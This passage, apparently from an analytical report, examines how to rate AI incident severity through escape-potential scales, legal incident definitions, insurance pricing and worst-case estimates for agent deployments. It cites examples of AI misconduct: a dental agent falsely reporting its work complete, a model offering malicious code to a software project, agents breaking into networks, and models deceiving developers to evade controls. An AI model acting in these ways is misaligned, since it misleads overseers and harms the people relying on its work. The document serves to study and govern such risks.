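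Williams and Yampolskiy rate access-seeking separately, on a scale of "escape potential". An AI system at the top level has the ability and the drive to break through most security. They recommend keeping such a system off every network, and thought in 2021 that no existing system came close to that level. A high score should also raise the estimate of maximum damage, because it means the list of targets is incomplete.

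### Rating an incident that hurt nobody

Researchers can also rate the harm directly. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (Das, Tay and colleagues, 2026) uses a ten-point scale based on what an action does to the world, who suffers, and whether the effects are reversible and bounded. A score of 2 means the action was misaligned but trivial and fully reversible. A 5 means irreversible harm to the organisation, an 8 means grave but bounded harm to life, liberty or safety, and a 10 means catastrophe.

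The scale includes a judgement about potential harm, although it looks like a scale of outcomes. An action that disables a last line of defence may hurt nobody at the time, but it scores 7, above recurring harm to people, which scores 6. That ordering is defensible if the safeguard protects a great deal.

Laws and public databases differ on the same point. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that most policy definitions require actual harm. The OECD counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU's AI Act sets a similar but stricter test for a "serious incident" and gives companies 2 to 15 days to report one, depending on the harm.

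Other definitions include near misses. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, accepts alleged "near harm" events. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) describe how a hazard inside a system becomes a "situation" when the system interacts with the outside world, which can then lead to a near miss or a harm event. The OECD, as quoted by Ezell and colleagues, has a separate category for an "AI hazard" that could plausibly lead to an incident.

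California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, mostly covers death, injury and catastrophe. It also requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get round their controls, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. An earlier version of New York's law would have set a threshold of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but New York has since adopted California's definition.

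The table applies these definitions to two incidents. In one, the dental agent, which has narrow permissions, says its list of merges is complete although the list stops at the letter M. In the other, Mythos 5 offers malicious code to a public software project during the British test, and the maintainer refuses it. Some of the answers are debatable.

| | Dental agent's false report | Mythos 5's malicious code |
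|---|---|---|
| Ten-point scale | 2 | About 2 by its result, much higher by what the code could have done |
| OECD incident | No | No |
| OECD hazard | Arguably | Yes |
| EU serious incident | No | No |
| AI Incident Database | Probably not | Yes, as a near harm |
| California's SB 53 | No | No, because the model deceived outsiders and not its developer |
| The utilities' model, adapted to AI | Low severity | Potentially serious, because only a person's vigilance prevented harm |

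The definitions that include near misses cover the malicious code, but most would leave out the dental agent. Yet the same model could be making the same false report about a hospital's allergy records. An investigator would learn this only by asking where else the model is deployed.

A definition broad enough to include the dental incident could easily become useless. Nearly every failure of a general-purpose model could do serious harm somewhere, just as nearly every workplace event could kill someone in freakish circumstances. The utilities solved this problem by judging each event by its most likely outcome. An AI developer could do the same, considering only the settings where customers already use the model. If 1 per cent of customers used it to update medication records, a false report that a task was finished would be a serious warning, even if it was discovered in a trivial case.

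To do this, the developer needs to hear about trivial cases. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Companies may be reluctant to report harmless failures to an authority that can fine them. Wei and Heim point to American aviation, where the regulator has outsourced its voluntary reporting system to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and can promise anonymity.

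Even with good reports, somebody would have to decide how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs across many deployments is one incident or many. A developer could change its apparent incident rate a thousandfold by choosing a different answer.

### What insurers need from the past

Insurers have a strong commercial reason to judge severity accurately, and they normally learn it from past claims. This works only if losses follow a stable or slowly changing pattern, and Trout and colleagues argue that losses from AI agents do not. A customer may change its model, tools and safeguards between the start of a policy and its renewal, and useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices.

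The losses in the existing record also differ from those many customers face. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits, which hardly includes the companies that deploy AI. An insurer can't learn much about a dental practice's AI agent from a copyright suit against the firm that trained the model.

In public data, Trout and colleagues see an index of AI incidents roughly doubling each year between 2023 and 2025 while an index of usage grew about 4.5-fold each year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 per cent over the two years. Meanwhile, the largest losses seemed to grow. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google over false statements in its AI search results, which allegedly cost the solar company contracts worth tens of millions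 of dollars.

This is only weak evidence that frequency is falling while severity rises. Trout and colleagues call the data too noisy and the period too short for strong conclusions, and their indices combine very different kinds of event. Also, if the number of incidents quadruples, the largest will usually be larger, even if each incident is no more likely to be severe than before. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which produced the analysis and stands to gain if insurers adopt the report's ideas.

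Rare large losses are hard to price even when the risk is stable. Suppose an insurer receives 100 AI claims a year, and on average one claim in 1,000 costs $10 million while the rest cost $5,000 each. The true average is about $15,000 per claim, but in nine years out of ten the insurer will see no large claim and will think the average is $5,000. If the risk were stable, the insurer could wait a few decades for a better estimate, but by then the AI models behind the early claims would be long out of use.

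Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley are reviewing their policies, although the recent break-ins by AI agents caused no reported damage. Most cyber policies assume a security event, such as a hacker's unauthorised entry, but an agent can cause a loss using access that its owner deliberately gave it. For example, a company might let an agent into its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. In that case there may be no intruder and no unauthorised access at the start.

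When past losses are a poor guide, insurers can model how a loss would happen. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that they do this mainly for catastrophic risks, where the stakes justify the expense. For smaller new risks, they usually offer limited cover and wait for claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives an encouraging example of modelling from nuclear power. With very little data, insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. A government report from the same period estimated one per 20,000 reactor-years.

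That success may not transfer to AI. A reactor keeps much the same design and fuel for decades, so engineers can trace the ways it might fail. Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well when they know what they are uncertain about. They priced terrorism poorly before 2001, and did the same with the business closures of the Covid pandemic, because they had not seriously considered those losses.

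Researchers who model insurance for AI agents have had to work in a similar way. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) bases its loss sizes on invented scenarios because there is no systematic history of claims. It uses records from other fields, such as cyber insurance, only to check that the amounts are realistic, not as evidence of how often agents fail.

Trout and colleagues want insurers to set prices using tests of the agent, its safeguards and how much the customer uses it. Trout expects cruder measures, such as the firm's size and line of business, to matter a great deal too. Those measures would give two similar dental practices the same premium, even if only one let its agent delete records.

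An insurer can always limit its own loss by capping the payout. A policy with a $1 million limit caps the severity for the insurer at that amount, whatever the agent does. But the customer or the victims bear any harm above that limit.

### Does a general-purpose model have a worst case?

Potential severity is useful only if it separates dangerous incidents from trivial ones, which may be impossible with a general-purpose model. The same model can write software, give medical advice and imitate a colleague's emails, so an imaginative analyst can connect almost any failure to a disaster. If every incident scores ten out of ten, the scores don't help a safety officer decide what to fix.

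The usual reply is that a deployment can have a worst case even if the model has none. Suppose an agent pays invoices, and the bank limits it to 20 payments a day of at most $500 each. The agent can lose at most $10,000 a day. If someone reviews the payments every seven days and can stop them, it can lose at most $70,000 between reviews. That figure is the same for a careless model and a scheming one, as long as neither can get around the bank's limits or the review.

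The reply is less convincing for total losses across deployments. If 10,000 dental practices gave the same agent broad permissions, and each faced a maximum loss of $400,000, one shared fault could in principle cost $4 billion. No practice would see that total in its own assessment. Insurers call this accumulation risk. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80 per cent of deployments. According to Claims Journal, some insurers are discussing exclusions for cases where one model causes losses at many organisations at once.

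The objection seems correct to me for an agent with an open internet connection and advanced hacking skills. The deployment then includes every system the agent could break into, and an honest analyst would have to write down a maximum too large to be useful. A manager can still act on that answer by closing the connection or restricting it to a few approved sites, which would make an estimate possible again. The answer also helps show which agents need such restrictions most urgently.

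An estimate for one deployment also goes out of date. The limit on Ariane 4's velocity figure was sound, but nobody recalculated it for Ariane 5. An AI agent would need a new estimate whenever it gets a new model, a new tool, wider permissions or a new group of people who rely on its output. Software could enforce part of this by blocking a new permission until somebody records a new worst case. Model updates from a supplier are harder to account for, because the customer may not know how much has changed. The customer could allow for this by basing the estimate on an intruder somewhat more skilled than the current model, as engineers design a beam to carry more than its expected load.

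Different analysts might also reach different estimates. The utilities' professionals agreed on only 64 per cent of judgements before they had common rules, even though they could see how high the ladder was. AI companies could easily repeat that exercise by giving 20 safety staff the same 14 incidents and list of permissions, then comparing their answers.
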